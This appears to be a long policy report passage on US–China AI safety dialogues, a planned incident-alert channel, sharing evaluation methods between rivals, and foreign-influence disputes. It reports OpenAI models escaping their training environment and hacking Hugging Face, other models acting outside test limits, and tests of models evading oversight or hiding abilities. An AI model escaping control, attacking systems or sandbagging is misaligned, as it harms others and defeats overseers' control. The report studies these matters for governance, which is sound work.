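On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington kept its chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue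 on AI*, 2026).

Xi visited Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said on 25 September that the visit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed to establish the dialogue, hold the next round in November and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

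Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had suggested something like this channel. Kahl proposed standard communication procedures before Bessent made his proposal, though Kahl's concerned military platforms. Xiao urged "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. However, officials could easily have reached the same idea without reading Kahl or Xiao. Governments have used hotlines for decades, and events that summer gave them a more immediate reason to want one. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that other models, including the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3, later acted outside the limits of their safety tests.

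According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that Trump had directed the dialogue on superintelligence, and that it would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping them under human oversight. A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the November round had taken place.

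Staffing matters because the talks grew out of trade negotiations, and finance and trade officials may not know whom to call about a malfunctioning drone or how to judge a report that a model has escaped from a test. The threshold for alerts matters too, because officials will start to ignore alerts if every failed safety test triggers one, while an alert triggered only by a disaster may come too late to be useful.

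### Compared with the scientists' dialogues

The two series overlap a little, since Fu Ying belongs to both, but otherwise they work quite differently.

| | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 14 rounds by June 2026 | Five by April 2026 |
| Access to officials | Former officials' own contacts, mostly out of public view | Scientists presented their warnings to senior officials in China |
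| Technical depth | Types of military failure, human control and definitions | Red lines, safety cases and thresholds for frontier models |
| Publicity | Quiet at first, with more essays and public panels since 2024 | A signed statement after every meeting |
| Main output | Parallel glossaries, a crisis model and signed essays | Consensus statements |

Kahl and Hass probably know better than most computer scientists how a proposal gets through a government and whom to ask about it, but this does not guarantee that officials will listen to them. Edelman acknowledged that an unofficial dialogue can never have better access than an official one, but hoped it could at least contribute better ideas.

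The scientists have more to offer on frontier models. The Brookings–Tsinghua publications discuss how a targeting system might fail, but they give no method for measuring whether a language model can help someone make a pathogen. China-US Focus has warned that track 2 dialogues on AI can focus too narrowly on geopolitics because they include too few technical experts and company representatives. The criticism is fair, although a dialogue about war also needs soldiers and diplomats.

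The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is harder to judge than the scientists' statements because its discussions are private. Anyone can compare the statements with later laws, but a remark that changed a general's mind in Munich would leave no public record. Most claims about the dialogue's influence therefore cannot be proved or disproved.

### Whether Beijing would bargain in good faith

Sceptics doubt, partly because of past experience, that Beijing would negotiate seriously on AI safety or keep to what it agreed. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund supported talks but wrote that recent engagement had produced little except frustration. A channel is also useful only if someone answers it, and Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally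 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

China's other aims give sceptics more reason for doubt. Beijing has objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up with American developers. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but China called the accusation groundless. Someone who believes the accusation would expect Beijing to sign a safety agreement and then use any pause to narrow the gap. Trump has similarly argued that slowing down would help China to catch up. By Kahl's own analysis, a promise about military AI would also be hard to verify.

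Former officials who favour talks reply that Washington gains from them even if it doesn't trust Beijing. Some told the South China Morning Post that the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Edelman and Kahl point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Edelman argues that shared interests are enough for talks, particularly the interest in keeping dangerous cyber and biological capabilities away from terrorists and criminals.

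Chinese officials learn about American weaknesses at the same meetings, which weakens the argument about insight. The Cold War comparison is also limited, because each superpower could count many of the other's missiles by satellite, but AI models cannot be counted that way. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no", he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

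The sceptics have the better case against a mutual limit on the most capable models, which would need verification. An incident channel needs much less trust, because each side wants to know whether a cyberattack on its power grid came from the other's government or from a runaway model. Sun told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only that both sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities. A government could still use the channel to lie about an attack, so the recipient would want some technical evidence with the message.

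The Chinese participants do not entirely agree about trust. In her response to Sisson, Xiao wrote that rebuilding basic mutual trust was "the only viable path forward", a much stricter condition than Sun set. Chinese experts, too, have doubts about American good faith. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would accept reciprocal exchange, including on methods of evaluating models, but not a passive role in frameworks defined by the United States.

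### What unofficial bodies do once governments talk

At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks show approval from the top in China, which Chinese institutions need before they engage seriously. No think tank can match this advantage. If the new dialogue lasts, some of the work that Hass and his colleagues have done since 2019 will become less necessary.

Edelman says unofficial talks are useful because officials don't have time to hold 100 hours of discussion or write a 50-page study on every question, and because they can disown an idea from an unofficial meeting if it turns out badly. Sun would like to extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, but the two countries would first have to decide which weapons count as strategic. He suggests starting that discussion in track 2, among think tanks, scholars and retired officers.

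The incident channel needs similar preparation. Sun wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. The teams have already published two glossaries and a draft list of failure types that officials could adapt. Chan suggested that governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, including cases that are already public. An unofficial group could test this first by checking whether American and Chinese experts classify a published incident, such as the Hugging Face attack, the same way.

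Unofficial meetings can also include companies, which own most of the models that might cause an incident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement. Tsinghua CISS has made a start by inviting the head of Alibaba's AI governance research centre to discuss what industry could contribute in the podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). The meetings would still need the engineers who would first notice a runaway model.

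Unofficial dialogues may also outlast official ones. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met five more times, while their governments held one formal meeting on AI risks.

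## What intermediaries can pass on about evaluation practice

By late 2026, nongovernmental intermediaries had passed a good deal of knowledge about AI safety between China and the West, but most of it was available in print to a careful reader of Chinese and English. The table lists kinds of knowledge from easiest to hardest to share, and shows which cases are known to have passed on each kind.

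| Kind of knowledge | Who passed it on | What got across |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue; Concordia AI | Two parallel glossaries; English explanations of Chinese terms |
| Threat scenarios | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue; scientists' dialogues; Concordia AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory | A model of a military crisis; warnings about cyberattacks and pathogens; a method for building scenarios |
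| Thresholds | Scientists' dialogues; Concordia AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Red lines without numbers; a framework with yellow and red lines |
| Public test sets | Concordia AI | American test sets, run in Beijing |
| Results on released models | Concordia AI | Scores for Chinese and Western models, combined into a risk index |
| Elicitation methods | Concordia AI, in part | Guidance drawn from published research; general advice at a 2024 forum |
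| Access to unreleased models | No known case | Nothing |
| Incident reports | No known case | Only proposals for how to send them |

The items are ordered mainly by what the giver could lose by sharing them. An author loses nothing by sharing a definition. Test results may embarrass a developer, but anyone with access to the released model could have produced them. For elicitation and every item below it, the owner gives up something a rival could use.

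Incident reports come last because some incidents are unknown outside the company. American and Chinese experts can discuss a published hack at any time, but a report of an unpublished one reveals to a rival which model failed and how, and it may have to arrive within hours to be useful.

The table may understate how much was passed on, since evaluators at closed meetings could have told each other more than the public accounts show. It also doesn't show that the test sets went almost entirely from the West to China. In a small sign of movement the other way, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could assess leading AI companies, cites the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The citation shows that Western researchers knew of the framework, but not that anyone used it.

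Evaluation scores depend so much on how testers obtained them that they have limited value without an account of the methods. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a World Internet Conference report whose leaders included Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, recommends starting with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods. It also recommends that testers distinguish a model's underlying harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If a Chinese team measured the first and a British team measured the second, their scores could appear to conflict even if both were correct.

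### Two dangers and three topics

In its 2024 brief on track 2 talks, IAPS judged topics by the risk of spreading dangerous know-how (proliferation) and the risk of revealing one's own side's capabilities (unintended capabilities disclosure). The proliferation risk is low if people can discuss the topic without non-public technical details, and the disclosure risk is low if they can discuss it without non-public information about anyone's capabilities.

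Intermediaries can easily pass on ideas about how much access an auditor should have to a model, because participants can discuss access standards, or ways to reward rigorous audits, without mentioning any particular system. They could still disclose too much by accident. IAPS notes that if someone mentions that a company has just begun testing for a certain dangerous capability, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to having it.

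Some tests check whether a model can evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself to another server. IAPS considered the technical details of these tests fairly safe to share, because it is hard to see how a rival could use a model's ability to escape its own operators as a weapon against another country. But it saw some risk. Methods for testing whether a model can replicate itself may also help people build better AI agents of any kind. And some advice is useful only for models above a certain capability level, so sharing it reveals that the speaker has such a model.

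This topic has become riskier since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and then hacked another company, using the same skills for both. A detailed account of how to bring out a model's ability to escape might therefore also teach listeners about cyberattacks. Participants could still discuss how to recognise evasion, or how to design tests that are harder for a model to spot.

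Techniques for bringing out a model's full ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are unsuitable for sharing, because they would also help an attacker, and so are the results, because they show what the tester's own models can do. IAPS adds that a government may prefer that a rival be unable to measure the rival's own offensive capabilities, because this makes it harder for the rival to plan to use them. It allows for an exception if the rival seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to attack anyone, but does not assess whether any country fits that description.

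The test is useful because organisers can apply it to an agenda before anyone travels. It doesn't weigh the danger of sharing against the danger of a rival testing its models badly, which IAPS deliberately left open. It also covers only disclosures that a government does not want. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes that the United States and China tell each other about their internal AI capabilities, partly to build trust for later verification. A scientist who volunteered the same facts at a private dialogue would create the problem IAPS describes.

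### Where rivals could cooperate

A broader assessment comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider four risks:

- Joint safety research could advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including their dangerous abilities.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing the knowledge.
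- It could expose secrets outside AI. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then assess four areas of work for these risks. They find that verification research and shared protocols are less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

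Verification is narrower than evaluation because it only checks a claim that someone has already made. Working out what data a model was trained on is evaluation, while checking a developer's statement that it used a particular dataset is verification. The checker learns little beyond whether the statement is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a partner who helps design a verification tool might build in a way to cheat. To guard against such cheating, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tool in public and paying people to find its flaws.

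Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a shared definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they mostly record what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model to write one. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

Evaluation methods are harder to share because the techniques testers use to elicit a model's capabilities may also help developers improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators found the instruction valuable, and developers later built it into some of their reasoning models. Joint testing adds another risk, because each partner may need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems,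 and could tamper with them.

They think rivals can still work together on some evaluations. They see limited risk in building a benchmark together or working on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content. General testing software is also fairly safe to share. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, uses Britain's Inspect, which helps a tester run questions and record answers but does not supply the expertise needed to bring out a hidden capability.

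These judgements rest on reasoning about how each kind of cooperation works, not on a record of past leaks. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to compare the benefits of different areas, which is an important limitation here. Writing down shared knowledge is safe largely because nobody learns much that is new, and an evaluator trying to learn why a foreign laboratory got a higher score needs the riskier kind of exchange. Two of Bucknall's co-authors, Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk, worked at the Safe AI Forum, which had an interest in finding topics that its dialogues could safely cover, though the other co-authors came from many other institutions.

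### Where the two countries already agree

Siddiqui also led *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a study with Ibrahim and colleagues that looked for common ground between the two countries in 44 government and company documents on AI, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original and sorted 430 passages by the risk or the type of governance they discussed. Two authors then independently rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

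| Overlap | Risks | Governance related to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, lack of robustness, weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information |

Both countries wanted standardised tests before and after release, but the content of those tests differed greatly, which the moderate rating for evaluations does not reflect. The tests in American documents were meant to show whether a model would make it easier to build a biological weapon than other tools, such as the internet, already do. The nearest Chinese equivalent, a set of tests by CAICT, included hazardous chemicals but grouped them with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A model that refused to name a banned chemical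 could pass such a test even if it gave useful help with the steps towards making one.

American companies and Alibaba also meant different things by external audits. The American companies had promised the White House testing by independent outsiders. Alibaba described a neutral third party as an option for companies that could not do the testing themselves. An intermediary that reported only that "both sides support external audits" would be accurate but not very helpful.

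Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments handle talks on testing for capabilities relevant to national security. They would leave reliability, robustness and adversarial testing of commercial products to standards bodies. For the scientists' dialogues, they suggest discussing how AI systems could help evaluate other AI systems, a subject already treated positively in both countries' documents. This division broadly matches the IAPS test, which would also keep the most dangerous details out of private meetings, partly because Siddiqui and colleagues set aside topics that seemed too sensitive, as they explain in the working-paper version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025).

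The study is a useful guide to what officials and companies had written by April 2024, when the researchers collected the documents, but a weaker guide to the present. About 85 percent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. China's latest official framework discusses deceptive models in far more detail than the documents in the sample did. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

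### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has provided the clearest example of Chinese and Western scientists agreeing on which evaluation research is worth sharing. In April 2025 its government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, which led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research problems. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University helped plan it, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the British government's AI safety institute, as well as Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum.

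Its central idea is an "area of mutual interest", meaning research that a developer would gain from sharing even with competitors. The contributors compare this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. They also think a company or country might want to warn others if it discovered that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world. But they exclude methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system, which they say "could be sensitive to share".

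Double-blind evaluation is a proposed technical way around some of the secrecy. The tester cannot directly access the model's parameters, and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the tester runs. The developer therefore does not have to worry that the tester will steal the model, and the tester does not have to worry that the developer will train it to pass. According to the 2025 text, engineers know that such systems are possible but still have to build them and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

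The agreement covered research priorities. Contributors took part as individuals, and nobody promised to share a test or a result. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Max Tegmark, one of the organisers, told Davies that companies wanted to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce". That probably made it easier for them to attend, but an evaluator's elicitation method may be one of those secrets.

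*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), the updated edition, followed a second meeting in May 2026. Concordia AI had a much larger role in this edition, helping to write the text as well as explaining it to people in China. Tse joined the steering committee, his colleague Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, and Kwan Yee Ng helped to coordinate the writing.

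The new edition also sets a higher standard for evaluation reports, which should record the version of the system, its tools and environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. An evaluator in another country could probably repeat the test with this information. But the 2025 contributors thought the elicitation procedure for a dangerous capability might be too sensitive to share, a warning that the equivalent passage of the 2026 edition does not repeat. Evaluators could reconcile detailed reporting with this concern by giving the full procedure to a trusted auditor and a summary to everyone else, though a foreign evaluator would then usually get the summary.

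### A hypothetical refusal test

In a hypothetical example, a British laboratory has written 400 harmful questions about biology to check whether models refuse to answer them. It wants a Chinese evaluator to use the test, and a nongovernmental intermediary offers to pass it on. The model being tested is open-weight, so both sides can download the same version and run it with the same settings.

The laboratory can publish the purpose of the test, the broad categories of question, the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal, and the overall score. It can also release the mildest questions, perhaps 100 of them. It has to withhold the other 300, because a well-chosen question can itself point an attacker in a useful direction. It must also withhold the reference answers and any prompts that got past the model's safeguards.

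Suppose the laboratory reports that the model refused 368 of the 400 questions, or 92 percent. The Chinese evaluator tries the 100 public questions and counts 98 refusals. If the laboratory is right, the model refused 270 of the 300 secret questions, or 90 percent. The evaluator cannot check this, because the public questions would still produce 98 refusals if the model had refused only 180 of the secret ones, which would make its overall rate 69.5 percent. Nor can the evaluator use the public questions to estimate the refusal rate on the secret ones, since the laboratory chose the public questions for being mild.

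The evaluator also cannot check the quality of the secret questions. They may contain alarming words that would lead any model to refuse, in which case a high refusal rate means very little. Without the reference answers, nobody in China can tell whether the 32 answers the model did give were accurate enough to help anyone.

Elicitation poses a worse problem. The laboratory might also report that its best prompts cut the refusal rate to 40 percent, while the evaluator's own attempts cut it only to 75 percent. The British testers may have been more skilful or may have exaggerated. The evaluator cannot tell which without seeing the prompts, and might reasonably but wrongly decide that the model was fairly safe.

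A random sample would be a strong check on the refusal count. Suppose the evaluator could have 30 of the secret questions picked at random and put to the model. If the true refusal rate on the full set were 60 percent, the model would have less than a one in 3,000 chance of refusing 27 or more of the 30, so the sample would almost certainly expose a claim of 90 percent as false.

The practical difficulty is that someone has to keep the questions secret while the model answers them, and convince the evaluator that the selection was random. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure systems that keep test data private, which might work. The intermediary could instead hold the questions itself, but it would need the security of a laboratory that handles dangerous information, and probably the consent of both governments. Few think tanks or nonprofits would want that responsibility.

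### Skill, access and warnings

Even if the British laboratory handed over its prompts, the Chinese evaluator would not learn everything the laboratory's testers knew. Elicitation is partly a tacit skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. When a model fails at a task, a tester has to judge whether it lacks the ability or only needs a better tool, a clearer instruction or more attempts. Good testers also allow for improvements that others may make after release. A report usually records the method that worked but omits most of the methods that failed and the hunches that led from one to the next.

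People pass on evaluation skills most easily by working on the same model together. An intermediary can introduce them and translate between them, but it could teach the skills itself only if its staff were experienced testers. The organisers of the scientists' dialogues also advised participants not to share technical specifics. Research partnerships are a more promising route. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China became the most frequent foreign partner of American authors of AI safety papers. But their figures exclude 2023 onwards, and most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. University researchers also rarely have access to a company's unreleased models.

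Only the developer can give that access, and its government may forbid it. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues class this as genuine collaboration because the two sides carried out a joint task. The two countries were allies, and their institutes were official bodies that could take responsibility for their staff. A think tank cannot promise OpenAI that a visiting Chinese tester will not copy anything, or assure DeepSeek that an American visitor will not report its weaknesses to Washington, and it has no power to punish either visitor afterwards.

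Governments can also decide that helping a rival is worth the risk, though a private researcher who made that decision alone could get into serious trouble. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries would benefit and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A method for detecting when a model is hiding its abilities might be a modern equivalent, if testers could describe it without revealing how to bring those abilities out.

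Incident reports also need direct contact, in their case for speed. The developer running a model will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong. The incident channel that the United States and China have planned would carry warnings directly between the two governments. Passing those warnings through a nonprofit would add a delay and another chance of a leak.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30 percent had such arrangements for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that any system for sharing incidents define what it covers, limit who may see sensitive details and restrict what they may do with them. It also recommends putting speed and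 usefulness ahead of completeness.

Intermediaries can help experts agree on definitions before an incident happens. Bucknall and colleagues consider incident standards a suitable subject for rivals because writing them doesn't require discussing any secret system. Companies and governments would still have to decide whether to send a warning.

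## Accusations of bias and foreign influence in the United States and China

Chinese scientists' participation in meetings with Westerners can cause political controversy even when they reveal no technical secrets. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in the US Capitol on the dangers of advanced AI. His guests were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue and Zeng joined over the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Both had signed statements at the scientists' dialogues. Within three months, six members of Congress had asked for a federal investigation of foreign influence on American AI policy.

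### The Sanders forum

Zeng told Sanders that nobody yet had the evidence or practical means to prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. Xue called international efforts to manage AI risks fragmented and the idea of a race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative". He wanted the two countries to look for "safe zones", such as work on safety standards and technical protocols. The Beijing-based newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

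Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the event before it began. He accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, according to the news site Domino Theory. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* also quotes Bessent as writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

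Fox News described the two guests as "Chinese AI governance officials" and noted that Xue chairs a committee backed by China's science ministry. The Washington Post called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

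Two weeks later, Bessent was in talks with China on the same subject. He said on 14 May that American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol for best practices (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). By November he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models, but warned against illusions about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

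A government can negotiate with a rival and still object when the rival's advisers speak at a senator's event, especially if the senator has a bill to promote. Sanders had introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres a month earlier. But Bessent objected to the speakers' nationality. In the remarks these outlets quoted, he did not accuse Xue or Zeng of hiding anything.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

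The Bitcoin Policy Institute published a much longer accusation on 18 May, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and earlier worked for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the dispute over data centres.

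Lyman argues that foreigners are turning Americans against AI through three channels:

- Chinese and Russian state media, which criticise American data centres while China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own.
- A group of US nonprofits that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai whom Lyman describes as aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.
- European donors, chiefly the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation in Geneva, which support groups that oppose data centres.

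Lyman places Xue and Zeng in the first channel because both have often written for or appeared on Chinese state media. He cites, for example, a 2022 article by Zeng in China Daily and Xue's February 2025 interview about DeepSeek with the state broadcaster CGTN. Lyman accuses the two men of following state media's "playbook", but he does not allege that anyone paid them to speak to Sanders or that they concealed their jobs. He says of the whole campaign that "none of this is hidden".

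Lyman gets two important details about Xue wrong. He puts the CGTN interview less than three months before the Sanders forum, but it took place 14 months before. The shorter gap would make the two appearances look much more like parts of one campaign. He also claims that Xue repeated his criticism of US export controls at the forum, but neither Xue nor Zeng mentions export controls or data centres in the remarks that Pekingnology transcribed.

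Lyman's point about their official roles is stronger. Sanders introduced Xue only as being from Tsinghua. Xue briefly mentioned the governance committee on which he and Zeng had worked, but he is also a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and the audience had good reason to want to know that. A counsellor (参事) is an adviser, though the title is easily confused with State Councillor (国务委员), one of the most senior positions in the government. An adviser may avoid publicly contradicting the government without taking orders from it.

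Lyman reports that six foreign-linked charitable funds have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, and that a significant portion now goes to the campaign against data centres. But the most specific figure he gives is much smaller. He cites $39 million in foreign donations, about 2 percent of the larger sum, to 12 groups that oppose data centres, and the groups may have spent much of it on other causes. The donors were mainly Swiss, British and Danish. Lyman leaves it to investigators to establish whether the three channels coordinate.

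Some American specialists on China doubted that arguments like Lyman's explained much or would persuade many people. According to Domino Theory, Samm Sacks thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting opinions Americans already held. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought it was bad politics to tell millions of Americans that the Communist Party had paid for their opinions.

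Lyman names neither the Safe AI Forum nor Concordia AI. The report's only connection to the intermediaries is that Xue and Zeng have attended some of their meetings. Xue also spoke at Concordia AI's Shanghai forum that July, two months after the report came out.

### Covert accounts on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) presents evidence of deception by the operators of two groups of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI banned both groups, which were probably run from China.

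Members of the first group posed as Americans and wrote short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the prices a power grid operator paid for capacity. OpenAI thought they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its members told ChatGPT to draw Trump in their cartoons and leave out Xi. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood websites with coordinated posts. OpenAI suspected a link to China's public security system but could not identify the institution.

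Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far influence campaigns spread. OpenAI has an interest in the matter because it needs data centres and because related accounts had falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. Outsiders also cannot inspect most of the prompts behind its conclusions. But a company trying to exaggerate the danger would probably not have reported that the campaigns failed.

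OpenAI did not accuse any scholar, nonprofit or dialogue. Neither group's reported posts were about pathogens or loss of control, the intermediaries' main subjects.

### The letter to the Justice Department

On 21 July, Representative Lance Gooden and five other members of Congress wrote to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, citing work by both Lyman and OpenAI. The letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) names Singham, his network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that Lyman had linked to the network in a second report. It does not mention Xue, Zeng, the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI.

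The six members wanted the department to find out whether groups had disclosed money from adversary governments, whether nonprofits were hiding foreign influence, and whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The 1938 law applies to people who do political work in the United States at the order, request or direction of a foreign government, organisation or person. They must register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do and who pays for it. The law exempts people whose work is purely academic or scientific.

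Sharing an opinion with Beijing does not make anyone a foreign agent. If an American nonprofit held a workshop in Shanghai with a Chinese laboratory that paid for the hall, and the scientists published a statement of their own views, the academic exemption would probably apply. If the laboratory then asked the nonprofit to lobby Congress against export controls and the nonprofit agreed, it would probably have to register as a foreign agent, even if the laboratory paid it nothing more.

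| Source | Whom it names | What it alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent's posts, as quoted | Sanders, and "foreign nationals" in general | Foreigners were advising Americans on regulation |
| Bitcoin Policy Institute | Xue, Zeng, state media, Singham's network, Wyss, the Oak Foundation and groups they fund | Promoting or funding opposition to American AI |
| OpenAI | No individuals behind the accounts | Posting political content under false identities |
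| Office of Rep. Gooden | Singham, his network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation | Foreign influence, possibly without the disclosures that the law requires |

The six members did not limit their request to the groups they named. The scientists at Oxford had asked governments to monitor large data centres, so an investigator who read "AI infrastructure" very broadly could take an interest in dialogues like theirs. The members themselves did not accuse such dialogues of anything.

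### Deception, hidden money and open exchange

The people behind the ChatGPT accounts lied about who was speaking, and a group with a secret foreign donor hides who funds it. By contrast, the speakers at the Sanders forum used their own names on a public livestream, and anyone could look up their positions.

These problems need different remedies. Social media companies can remove fake accounts. Lyman wants Congress to make nonprofits that work on policy publish their foreign funding, which would help expose secret donors but would not affect an event like Sanders's. The audience at such an event mainly needs to know what official positions the speakers hold and how free they are to disagree with their government.

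Treating open exchanges as covert operations could also make them worse. Chinese scientists who expect to be attacked whenever they appear under their own names have a reason to stay away, or to meet Americans only in private, where nobody can check what they say. American hosts would have similar reasons to keep guest lists secret. But hosts who leave out a guest's government role make the suspicion easier to sustain, so organisers could reduce some of it by disclosing those roles.

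### Suspicion of Western safety work

Critics can also make the opposite complaint, that the money behind AI safety has contributed to American hostility to China. The best evidence is in donors' own lists of grants. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's 2024 list included $300,000 for the Center for AI Safety to support research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. It also included $500,000 for the scientists' dialogues.

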